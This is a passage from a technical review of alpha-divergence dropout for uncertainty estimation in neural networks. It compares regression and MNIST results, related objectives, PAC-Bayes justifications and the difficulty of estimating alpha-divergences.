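This is smallest when $s$ equals the RMSE, where it is $1.42+\log\mathrm{RMSE}$. An NLL well below that value means the predictive distribution usefully changes its width or shape from input to input, for example by being wide where the errors are large. The next table compares the NLL with the single-width value, which is approximate because it uses RMSEs that Li and Gal averaged over several splits of the data.

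| Dataset | Best single width, alpha 0 | Actual, alpha 0 | Best single width, alpha 0.5 | Actual, alpha 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.44 | 1.75 | 1.52 | 0.74 |
| Yacht | 1.14 | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Concrete | 3.01 | 2.98 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Protein | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 |

On Energy and Yacht, ordinary dropout does worse than a single well-chosen error bar for all inputs, while dropout at alpha 0.5 beats it, by a wide margin on Energy. This is decent evidence that the spread at alpha 0.5 carries information about individual inputs on these two datasets. On Protein, neither version improves on a single error bar.

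The NLL can't show whether a poor spread is too wide or too narrow. On Energy at alpha 0, constant standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.64 both give an NLL of 1.75. The smaller value is correct if variational inference made the network overconfident, as Li and Gal's argument implies, and the larger is correct if the noise precision was too low, as the results of Mukhoti and colleagues suggest. The NLL for HMC on Yacht is also ambiguous, since it fits a standard deviation of about 1.9 or 0.28.

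The test points also come from the same source as the training points, so a good test score is weak evidence about the predictive spread in gaps in the training data or far from that data.

### Digits and perturbed images

For classification, Li and Gal trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, with a dropout rate of 0.5, 10 passes per example in training and 100 at test time. Alpha 0.5 gave the best accuracy, and its log-likelihood matched that of alpha 1. Alpha 0 was worst on both measures. In a small convolutional network with dropout only before its fully connected layers, however, alpha 0 beat alpha 1 and did about as well as 0.5. Li and Gal ran each setting only three times, so the reversal might not hold in a larger test, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher alpha helps every classifier.

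Li and Gal also measured spread more directly, using predictive entropy. They took MNIST test images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and moved every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that reduced the probability of the predicted class. They tried steps from 0 to 0.5 on dropout networks and a plain network, all with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. At a step of 0.2, the plain network confidently mislabeled a digit that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks made mistakes too, but their entropy rose as the step grew. They lost less accuracy than the plain network, especially the one trained at alpha 1.

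In a targeted version of the attack, Li and Gal pushed images of other digits towards the class 0 in steps of 0.01. The plain network confidently labelled a 7 as a 0, while the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps. By the time the dropout networks became confident, the images looked like zeros.

Entropy rose in all the dropout networks, including the one at alpha 0, so most of this effect probably comes from dropout rather than the new objective. Predictive entropy also combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, although Li and Gal interpret it as epistemic. They describe the results as initial and note that some attacks keep images close to the training data. Later research found that attackers who know how a detector works can often design images that evade it.

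### The cost of more passes

Li and Gal measured training time on MNIST for a network with four layers of 1,024 units, using alpha 1. With one pass per example, the method is ordinary dropout, so the experiment also compares the dropout and alpha-divergence objectives.

| Passes per example | Test accuracy | Test log-likelihood | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | about −600 | under 1,000 seconds |
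| 10 | 98.8% | about −500 | about 3,000 seconds |
| 100 | 98.8% | about −500 | much longer |

These log-likelihoods are presumably sums over the 10,000 test images, so the gain from ten passes is about 0.01 per image. Using ten passes roughly triples the training time and does not change accuracy. Li and Gal suspect that other programs on the same machine may have slowed the run with 100 passes.

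The earlier example with three equally likely masks shows why ten passes are usually enough. At alpha 1, the average loss is about 0.72 with ten passes and 0.70 with a hundred, close to its limit of 0.69.

Ten passes need up to ten times the computation per training step, though a graphics processor can run some of them in parallel. The same computation could train a deep ensemble of ten networks. Li and Gal did not include such an ensemble in their comparison, which is an important omission because ensembles beat ordinary dropout in most of the tests on image classifiers.

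### Gaussian dropout

In *Alpha-Divergences in Variational Dropout*, Mazoure and Islam apply the idea to Gaussian dropout with a learned noise variance, but they use alpha in a different part of the objective. Li and Gal use it to change how the data term combines the passes, and they keep the KL divergence to the prior. Mazoure and Islam replace that KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order alpha and keep the usual data term, which penalises every pass separately. Changing alpha in their method therefore doesn't let one sample of the weights make up for another.

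They trained networks of several sizes on MNIST, with five runs for each setting. When the weights shared their noise, test error was lowest at order 1, the ordinary KL divergence on their scale, and this advantage held as the networks grew. When each weight had its own noise, every order did equally well. They conclude that the KL divergence remains a good choice for variational dropout.

Mazoure and Islam's results are weak evidence against alpha-divergences in general, because they report only classification error and accuracy, which most changes in predictive spread do not affect. Their penalty is also mathematically infinite. It averages $q(\epsilon)^{-a}/|\epsilon|$ over Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, where $a$ is the order, but a Gaussian has positive density at zero and the integral of $1/|\epsilon|$ near zero is infinite. They estimated the average from 100,000 random draws and fitted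 a polynomial to the results, so the penalty they trained with depends on the number of draws.

### A more flexible distribution over weights

Dropout can widen its distribution over weights, $q$, only by making the weights larger, which might hide alpha's effect. *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference*, by Rodríguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato, keeps Li and Gal's objective but makes $q$ far more flexible. One network turns random noise into a full set of weights for the predicting network, and another estimates the KL divergence to the prior.

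In the clearest example, the output is $10\sin x$ or $10\cos x$ with equal probability, plus noise of variance 1. With alpha near 0, the method had an NLL of 3.05 and an RMSE of 5.10, and its samples didn't reproduce the two branches. A Gaussian with a constant width equal to that RMSE would also have an NLL of 3.05, so the method did no better than one constant error bar. With alpha 1, the NLL fell to 2.17, close to the best possible value of about 2.1, while the RMSE hardly changed, at 5.18. The change was abrupt, with values of alpha below 0.5 behaving like 0 and values above 0.5 behaving like 1.

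In this example, the two branches are in the data, and more observations wouldn't remove them. At alpha 1, the network represents them by spreading its weights, so we can't interpret that spread as uncertainty from lack of data.

On eight of the small regression datasets, each with 20 random splits, higher alphas generally gave better log-likelihoods and lower alphas gave better RMSEs. Intermediate alphas had the best average rank on both measures. The pattern also appeared on Year and on a set of two million flight delays, where large alphas gave unstable and generally worse RMSEs. On six small binary classification problems, alpha had no clear effect. Rodríguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato suspect the datasets were too small to show one.

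### Using alpha after training

Hortúa, Malago and Volpi (2020) measured epistemic spread and interval coverage directly in *Reliable Uncertainties for Bayesian Neural Networks using Alpha-divergences*. They simulated 50,000 maps of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, and trained a convolutional network to recover the three physical parameters behind each map. The network had Gaussian weights instead of dropout but used the same objective as Li and Gal. Hortúa and colleagues tried alphas from −2 to 3, since the formula also works outside the range 0 to 1.

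No value of alpha produced a calibrated network during training. In a calibrated network, 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Large alphas reduced the miscalibration, but very large ones made training numerically unstable.

Hortúa and colleagues trained the network once with the ordinary KL objective, then used alpha only to retrain the last layer. Some versions also rescaled the predicted noise. This method gave good calibration for alphas between about 1 and 1.5, with the lowest test NLL near 1. It also takes much less computation than retraining the whole network for each alpha.

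Epistemic uncertainty rose with alpha, except when only the noise was rescaled, which can't affect epistemic uncertainty. Fit worsened as alpha rose, and the mean prediction explained the largest share of variance at negative alphas. These results are the most direct measurement of the trade-off, though they come from one kind of data and one architecture.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Alpha-divergence dropout now seems to be rare, and recent work on dropout mostly changes other things. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) combines the forward passes with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes dropout's poor calibration relative to ensembles largely to its sensitivity to the dropout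 rate, and recommends searching for a better rate.

Alpha and Rényi objectives are still used elsewhere in statistics. *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) applies them to linear models in which most coefficients are zero, and *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas* (2026) applies them to approximations that model dependence between variables.

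Koermer and Klein's 2025 study, *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, fitted small networks with Gaussian weights to two synthetic problems, using 750 combinations of settings for each problem and objective. Alpha, the order of the divergence, explained on its own at most 1% of the variation in either RMSE or interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss. The learning rate explained 9% to 13%. Most of alpha's influence came through interactions with other settings.

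On the problem with two inputs, RMSE was lowest near the end of the alpha scale identified with ordinary variational inference, and the interval score was best near the opposite end. This agrees with the other studies, but the uncertainty was high. Also, at the end identified with variational inference, the printed formula, taken literally, gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one variational inference uses. On the problem with one input, no value of alpha was clearly best.

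The method closest to Li and Gal's is an ensemble. In *Soft Specialists* (2026), Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan use the same loss but replace the random masks with 8 or 10 LoRA adapters, trained together on one frozen language model. With alpha 0, the adapters performed alike on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. With alpha 0.8, they specialised, mostly by improving on different questions that the original model had got wrong.

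They also trained adapters on human preferences and measured how often each adapter refused a request. The table gives results on prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful.

| Model | Average refusal rate, alpha 0 | Average refusal rate, alpha 0.8 | Variance, alpha 0 | Variance, alpha 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 23% | 30% | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.096 |
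| Nemotron-3-8B | 45% | 49% | 0.060 | 0.141 |

Disagreement on ambiguous prompts at least doubled in all three models, but it hardly changed on clearly harmless and clearly harmful ones. A user would want the spread to grow only on ambiguous inputs. However, the average refusal rate also rose, and the study compares only two values of alpha. Adapters can also differ much more freely than dropout masks, so a dropout network might not show an effect of this size.

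### Choosing alpha

If only the average prediction matters, ordinary dropout makes sense, since a higher alpha requires extra training and tends to leave the RMSE unchanged or slightly worse. If the log-likelihood matters, alpha 0.5 with ten passes is a reasonable starting point. On Li and Gal's ten datasets, its negative log-likelihood was never more than 0.07 above the best of the three alphas, while alpha 1 was up to 0.12 above the best and alpha 0 was 1.01 above it on Energy. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, using Gaussian distributions over the weights, also found that 0.5 usually predicted better than values near 0 or equal to 1.

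It makes sense to tune the dropout rate, noise precision and training time of an ordinary dropout network before running the extra passes, because this tuning closed about half of the gap on Energy and Concrete. The noise precision then needs tuning again for each alpha, since the regression loss depends on the product of alpha and the noise precision. The comparison has to use held-out data, not the training loss.

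Models that output long sequences need a smaller alpha. The log-likelihood of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so small differences add up. If two adapters differ by 0.05 per token, they differ by 20 over a 400-token answer. The better one then counts about 500 million times as much as the other in training at alpha 1, and 2.7 times as much at alpha 0.05. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues describe alpha as a temperature for this reason. They also propose using the gradients and curvature of the loss to estimate the lowest alpha at which spreading the weights starts to help.

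For a network that takes a lot of compute to train, the approach of Hortúa and colleagues is the least compute-intensive way to try several alphas. The user trains the network normally and then retrains only the last layer with each alpha. In a dropout network, this can change only the last layer's contribution to the spread, and nobody seems to have tested the approach on such networks. The user should also check that the intervals from the alpha with the best log-likelihood contain the true values at the stated rate, since a good log-likelihood doesn't guarantee this.

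## Does a higher alpha bring the weights closer to the true posterior?

Li and Gal give two explanations for the better log-likelihoods at alpha 0.5 and 1. Their main one is that ordinary variational inference makes $q$ too narrow, and a larger alpha widens it towards the true posterior. They also remark that at alpha 1 the loss directly optimises the predictive log-likelihood of each training point. If this second explanation is right, the networks score better because they are trained on the same measure used to test them, and $q$ may be far from the posterior.

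The two explanations imply different results as data accumulate. The posterior of a simple model narrows to a point, whereas a distribution trained for prediction narrows only if a single setting of the weights predicts best.

### One set of weights or one per data point

With prior $p_0$ and likelihood $f_n(W)$ for data point $n$, the loss at alpha 1 is

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_0]-\sum_{n=1}^N\log\mathbb E_q\left[f_n(W)\right].$$

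In Bayes' rule, a single unknown $W$ generates all the data, so the likelihood of the dataset is $\prod_n f_n(W)$. The loss above instead averages over $W$ separately for each data point, so its sum is the log-likelihood of a different model, in which each data point has its own weights, drawn independently from $q$.

Suppose a model predicts the constant $w$ with noise variance 0.25, and the data are −1 and 1. The single value $w=0$ gives each point a log-likelihood of −2.23. A $q$ that puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1 gives each point −0.92 if we average the likelihoods before taking the log, as the loss at alpha 1 does, and −4.23 if we take the log first, as the ordinary variational loss does. So the loss at alpha 1 favours the split, and the ordinary loss favours $w=0$. The true posterior under a flat prior is consistent with the ordinary loss here. Its density at 0 is about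 55 times its density at −1 or 1, because each of those values explains one observation well and the other very poorly.

In ordinary dropout, drawing a new mask for each example is only a way to estimate an average, but at alpha 1 the new masks are in effect part of the model.

### A model with one parameter

The two-point example extends to any number of observations. Suppose the data have variance $s^2$ around their mean, the model is $y\sim\mathcal N(w,1/\tau)$, and $q$ is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The Gaussian average has a closed form, and the loss for one point is, up to a constant,

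$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\log(1+\alpha\tau v)+\frac{\tau(y-m)^2}{2(1+\alpha\tau v)}.$$

The best $m$ for many data points is their mean, which replaces $(y-m)^2$ by $s^2$ on average. The KL term does not grow with $N$, so its share of the loss vanishes. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $1+\alpha\tau v=\alpha\tau s^2$, so

$$v=\max\left(0,\;s^2-\frac{1}{\alpha\tau}\right).$$

If the data have variance 1 and the model assumes a variance of 0.25, the best $v$ is 0.75 at alpha 1, 0.5 at alpha 0.5, and 0 at alpha 0.25 or below. The true posterior's variance goes to zero whatever the alpha.

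The next table shows results at finite $N$, with the KL term added under a standard Gaussian prior. The data have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Noise variance in the model | $N$ | Exact posterior variance | $v$ at alpha 0.5 | $v$ at alpha 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (too small) | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.505 | 0.753 |
| 0.25 (too small) | 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 (correct) | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 0.105 |
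| 1 (correct) | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

In the top two rows, the spread in $w$ makes up for noise that the model left out. At alpha 1, the predictive variance is $0.75+0.25=1$, which equals the variance of the data. The expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a new observation falls from 2.23 at alpha near 0 to 1.44 at alpha 0.5 and 1.42 at alpha 1, while the RMSE is the same at all three. But someone using MC dropout's usual split, where the variance across passes counts as epistemic, would report the 0.75 as epistemic variance after 10,000 observations, and more data would never reduce it.

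When the noise level is right, the extra spread does vanish as $N$ grows, but $q$ still doesn't match the posterior. For large $N$ and alpha below 1, the variance $v$ of $q$ is about $1/[N\tau(1-\alpha)]$, while the posterior variance is $1/(N\tau)$, so alpha 0.5 doubles the variance however large $N$ is. At alpha 1, $v$ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. The match is closest as alpha approaches 0, where it becomes exact. The mismatch barely affects prediction, and even at alpha 1 the excess loss per observation is only about $1/(4N)$. A good test score therefore doesn't show that the width of $q$ is right.

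The doubling occurs because black-box alpha shares one site across all data points. Power expectation propagation with a separate site for each point would recover the exact posterior here, because every likelihood is Gaussian in $w$. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues acknowledge that sharing introduces a bias even in such simple cases. The absolute difference between the variances shrinks as the dataset grows, but their ratio stays at 2.

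### If the noise level is also learned

If training chooses $\tau$ as well as $v$, the best precision for a given $u=1+\alpha\tau v$ is $\tau=u/s^2$, and the loss becomes $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)\log u$ plus a constant. For any alpha below 1, this loss is smallest at $u=1$, where $v=0$, so the model correctly attributes all the variation to noise.

At alpha 1 the loss, apart from its KL term, depends only on the sum $v+1/\tau$, so for large $N$ the data can't distinguish uncertain weights from noisy observations. Only the KL term depends on how the sum is split. With a standard Gaussian prior and data of variance 1, that term is smallest at $v=1$, which leaves no observation noise. Learning the noise level at alpha 1 is therefore risky if the user wants to interpret the two variances separately. Lai, Linero and Yao (2024), in *Predictive variational inference*, describe the same ambiguity in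 a normal model whose mean and scale can both vary, and add a regulariser to resolve it.

### The same correction with dropout masks

Dropout can't set $v$ freely, but a wide network can come close by using Foong and colleagues' construction, a pair of identical hidden units with opposite output weights, which adds variance without changing the mean. Ordinary dropout training always does better without the pair. With a positive alpha, the pair lowers the loss if the network's mean squared error on the training data, $s^2$, exceeds $1/(\alpha\tau)$, the same threshold as in the Gaussian model. With enough data, this reduction outweighs the weight decay. A network that fits its training data closely has a small $s^2$, so a positive alpha doesn't push it towards a wider spread in this way, however poorly the training data constrain its predictions on other inputs.

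### The case for predicting well with a wrong model

Every model is wrong to some extent, so a method that compensates for the error may be more useful than one that finds the wrong model's posterior. Lai and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which the model assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. Their $q$ converges to a Gaussian with variance 3, matching the formula above at alpha 1, while the exact posterior collapses to a point.

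The spread has a clear meaning when a parameter actually varies. They analysed microscope images of a molecule whose bond angle differs from one copy to the next, and their method recovered the distribution of angles in the population, while the exact posterior concentrated on a single angle. They also use the spread to check models, since variance that remains even with large amounts of data indicates misspecification. A neural network's weights don't correspond to anything that varies from one data point to the next, so their spread is harder to interpret.

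A more formal argument comes from PAC-Bayes theory. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) A PAC-Bayes bound says that, with high probability over the random choice of training data, and for every $q$ at once, the expected loss on new data is at most

$$\text{training loss}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_0]+\text{terms that do not involve }q}{N}.$$

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of weights drawn from $q$, the $q$ with the lowest bound is the Bayesian posterior. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, points out that this bound applies to the average loss of single draws, but anyone who averages predictions cares about the loss of the averaged prediction, which is never larger. For large $N$, the posterior is the best choice only if no mixture of weight settings predicts better than the best single setting.

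Masegosa tightens the bound by subtracting a term that measures how much the draws disagree. For the three passes that gave the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average loss is 1.03 and the loss of the average probability is 0.69. If 0.9 is the largest probability any mask can give, Masegosa's two versions of the correction lower 1.03 to 0.97 and 0.89. Like a positive alpha, they reduce the penalty for disagreement. In a linear regression that understated the noise, the resulting $q$ had a large variance in the intercept, as in the one-parameter result.

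Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC$^m$-Bayes*, bound the loss of an average over $m$ draws directly. Their objective is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb E\left[\log\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m f_n(W_j)\right]+\frac{1}{\beta N}\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_0].$$

With $\beta=1$, this is the alpha-divergence dropout loss at alpha 1 with $m$ passes. With $m=1$, it is ordinary variational inference. So the loss can be justified for any finite number of passes without using divergences from the posterior. The bound gives a reason to minimise the loss but no numerical guarantee, because part of the bound depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

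Morningstar and colleagues tested this question on three regression problems with 10,000 points each, using small networks with Gaussian weights and a fixed noise variance. The table gives the KL divergence between the learned and true predictive distributions.

| What the model gets wrong | Ordinary variational inference | Masegosa's tighter bound | PAC$^m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise too small | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
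| Noise assumed constant | 20.3 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| Two branches, one assumed | 14.2 | 11.6 | 0.15 |

These gains are huge, but the models were badly wrong. If the figures are in nats, 46 is roughly what a Gaussian prediction with the right mean and a standard deviation ten times too small would score. A user who noticed this could fix most of the error by changing the noise variance. The two-branch problem makes a better case, since no choice of variance would fix the misfit there. When the task was to predict the lower half of an image from the upper half, the gain grew with $m$ at first and then levelled off or reversed.

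McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, optimise the same objective over all distributions, not just a convenient family. They argue that if no setting of a theory's parameters can explain a measurement, as with the disputed expansion rate of the universe, more of the same data shouldn't make scientists more certain of the best-fitting setting. Their distribution instead weights each setting by the fraction of the data that it describes best.

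In one of their regressions, a coefficient is 2 for about half the observations and −2 for the rest. A standard posterior concentrates on one value, while theirs can represent both. They prove that their predictions are at least nearly as good as those of the usual method when the model is right, strictly better when some mixture of parameter settings beats every single setting, and asymptotically correct when a mixture matches the truth exactly. Their calibration guarantee holds only in that last case.

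These results do not automatically carry over to dropout. McLatchie and colleagues state that their results on predictive performance do not apply to variational approximations, and a dropout distribution is a particularly restricted one. They sampled from their distribution by simulating a flow of particles. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) have since derived an approximation whose density can be evaluated at any given point, so ordinary sampling methods work on it.

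### The case against, from image classifiers

In *On the Performance of Direct Loss Minimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Wei and Khardon tested the idea on networks closer to those in practical use and found that it did worse than ordinary variational inference. They call training on the log of the averaged likelihood direct loss minimisation. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and a 20-layer residual network, on four image datasets, with independent Gaussian weights, five weight samples per training step and a KL term scaled to a tenth of its usual size.

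Direct loss minimisation sometimes matched ordinary variational inference on test NLL but was worse in most runs and never better. Ordinary variational inference often reached a lower value of the direct loss than training on the direct loss did. Wei and Khardon then trained on the direct loss starting from the ordinary solution. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, this slightly improved the direct loss but worsened the test loss, so a poor starting point was not the cause of the poor results. Removing the KL term made both methods worse. Four further changes, including a smoothed loss and learned priors, sometimes helped the direct method but never enough to beat ordinary variational inference.

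They blame difficult optimisation and overfitting. The gradients may explain the overfitting. Training at alpha 1 barely corrects a weight sample that gets an example wrong if other samples get it right. Ordinary training makes every sample fit on its own, which seems to act as a useful regulariser. A classifier also has less to gain from the correction for noise, because the softmax can already output any class probabilities at each input, whereas a regression model with one fixed variance can't represent noise that varies between inputs. That would fit the dropout results, where a higher alpha helped most on some regression datasets and gave mixed results on MNIST. Wei and Khardon caution that nobody has a good test for misspecification in image classification.

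Direct loss minimisation has done better elsewhere. According to Wei and Khardon, it significantly beat ordinary variational inference in sparse Gaussian processes when both objectives had exact formulas, and was better or comparable when they needed sampling. They also question Morningstar and colleagues' evidence on classification, which compares the methods at equal values of the KL term. The two methods may not reach equal values when fully trained, so the comparison doesn't show which one to prefer.

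### Bias from a few passes

The log of a noisy average is biased low, so training with $K$ passes overstates the loss and penalises disagreement between the passes more than the exact loss does.

For a small spread we can work out the effect exactly. The log of the average of $K$ exponentials depends on the variance among those $K$ values, and the expected variance within a sample of $K$ is $(K-1)/K$ of the true one. The change in the loss from a small variance $v$ at a point with error $e$ is then

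$$\frac{\tau v}{2}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,\alpha\tau e^2\right).$$

Using $K$ passes therefore acts like multiplying alpha by $(K-1)/K$. One pass gives an alpha of 0, two passes halve alpha, and ten passes reduce an alpha of 1 to 0.9. This agrees with Li and Gal's report that Hernández-Lobato and colleagues found the bias usually negligible next to the sampling noise. It also fits Li and Gal's timing experiment, where using more than ten passes brought no further gain.

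The approximation becomes poor when the passes differ greatly. Then one pass gets nearly all the weight, and the other $K-1$ contribute almost nothing.

### Why the real alpha-divergence is hard to minimise

The natural objective for bringing $q$ closer to the posterior is the alpha-divergence from the whole posterior, rather than the loss that treats each data point separately. Estimating this divergence means weighting each sampled $W$ by a power of $p(W\mid D)/q(W)$. This ratio is a product over all the data and, for independent weights, over every dimension, so small differences accumulate and one sample can easily outweigh all the others.

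Geffner and Domke (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, measured the signal-to-noise ratio of gradient estimators that are correct on average. This ratio is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared length of its estimate. For alpha near 0 and independent dimensions, the ratio for each parameter doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For any other alpha, each dimension where $q$ and the target differ multiplies the ratio by a factor below one.

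The test case had a standard Gaussian target and a $q$ that started with standard deviation 2 in each dimension. At alpha 0.4, each added dimension multiplies the ratio by 0.84, so it falls to 29% of its one-dimensional value in 8 dimensions and to about $2\times10^{-10}$ of that value in 128. In the experiments, alpha near 0 converged in about 30 steps in 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. With any larger alpha in 128 dimensions, training made almost no progress, even with 10,000 samples per gradient.

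The other common estimators divide the sample weights by their sum. This controls the noise but introduces a bias, which Geffner and Domke (2021) measured in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*. Their target was a Gaussian whose variances ran from near 0.2 to 10, and $q$ had one shared variance. In high dimensions, the best shared variance is about 5.1 for $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$ and 2.5 for $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$. With 10 dimensions and at least 100 samples, the estimator for $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$ found almost exactly the right variance. With 100 and 1,000 dimensions, its result moved towards the best variance for $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$, as did the results of most of the other estimators.

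The same thing happened in logistic regression. A hundred samples were enough for a model with 61 weights, but for one with 120 weights, even 1,000 samples gave variances close to those of ordinary variational inference. The means were right for both models. From 100 dimensions up, two samples received nearly all the importance weight, however many were drawn. When one sample dominates, the gradient is close to the single-draw gradient of ordinary variational inference, except that the draw is the best of $K$ instead of a random one. This may explain the drift, though Geffner and Domke know of no proof.

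The dropout loss mostly avoids this problem. Li and Gal's version weights each forward pass by its likelihood for one data point and keeps an ordinary KL term for the prior, so the ratio over all the weights never appears. The number of weights matters only through how much the network's outputs vary. But the loss is easy to estimate because it doesn't compare $q$ with the whole posterior. Training a large network with a divergence that does make that comparison would probably take far too many samples or end up close to ordinary variational inference.

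### What has dropout itself been through?

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from Gaussian weights or from small statistical models.

| Claim | Where the evidence comes from | Tested with dropout? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher alpha can improve test log-likelihood | small regression datasets, MNIST | yes |
| A few passes are enough | MNIST at alpha 1, with 1, 10 and 100 passes | yes |
| The extra spread makes up for a wrong noise model | the one-parameter formula, toy regressions | no |
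| $q$ settles on the mixture that predicts best | theory and small statistical models | no |
| Training on the averaged likelihood hurts image classifiers | Gaussian weights, two convolutional networks | only small MNIST networks, with mixed results |
| High-dimensional estimates drift to $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\Vert\,p]$ | Gaussian $q$, divergence from the whole posterior | no |
| $q$ gets closer to the true posterior | Gaussian posteriors, divergence from the whole posterior | no |

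Li and Gal's comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) doesn't settle whether $q$ gets closer to the posterior, because it covers only test scores.

On the Energy dataset, dropout at alpha 0.5 beat HMC on NLL despite a much larger RMSE. This favours the explanation from direct training, because a distribution that was only getting closer to the posterior would have no obvious reason to outperform it. With an RMSE of 0.48, HMC could have reached an NLL of about 0.69 by using one well-chosen error bar for every prediction, but its actual NLL was 0.93. The noise level in the HMC model was therefore probably wrong, and a positive alpha helps in that situation.

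Li and Gal's full results also include a network with Gaussian weights and ordinary variational inference. On Energy, its NLL of 0.77 nearly matched that of dropout at alpha 0.5, and its RMSE of 0.51 was less than half as large. The direction of the KL divergence can't have been the main obstacle on that dataset, because this network used the same direction as ordinary dropout. On Yacht, however, the Gaussian network's NLL was 1.77 against 1.08 for dropout at alpha 0.5, with almost the same RMSE, so the spread does seem to have mattered there. Neither dataset shows whether that spread would shrink with more data.
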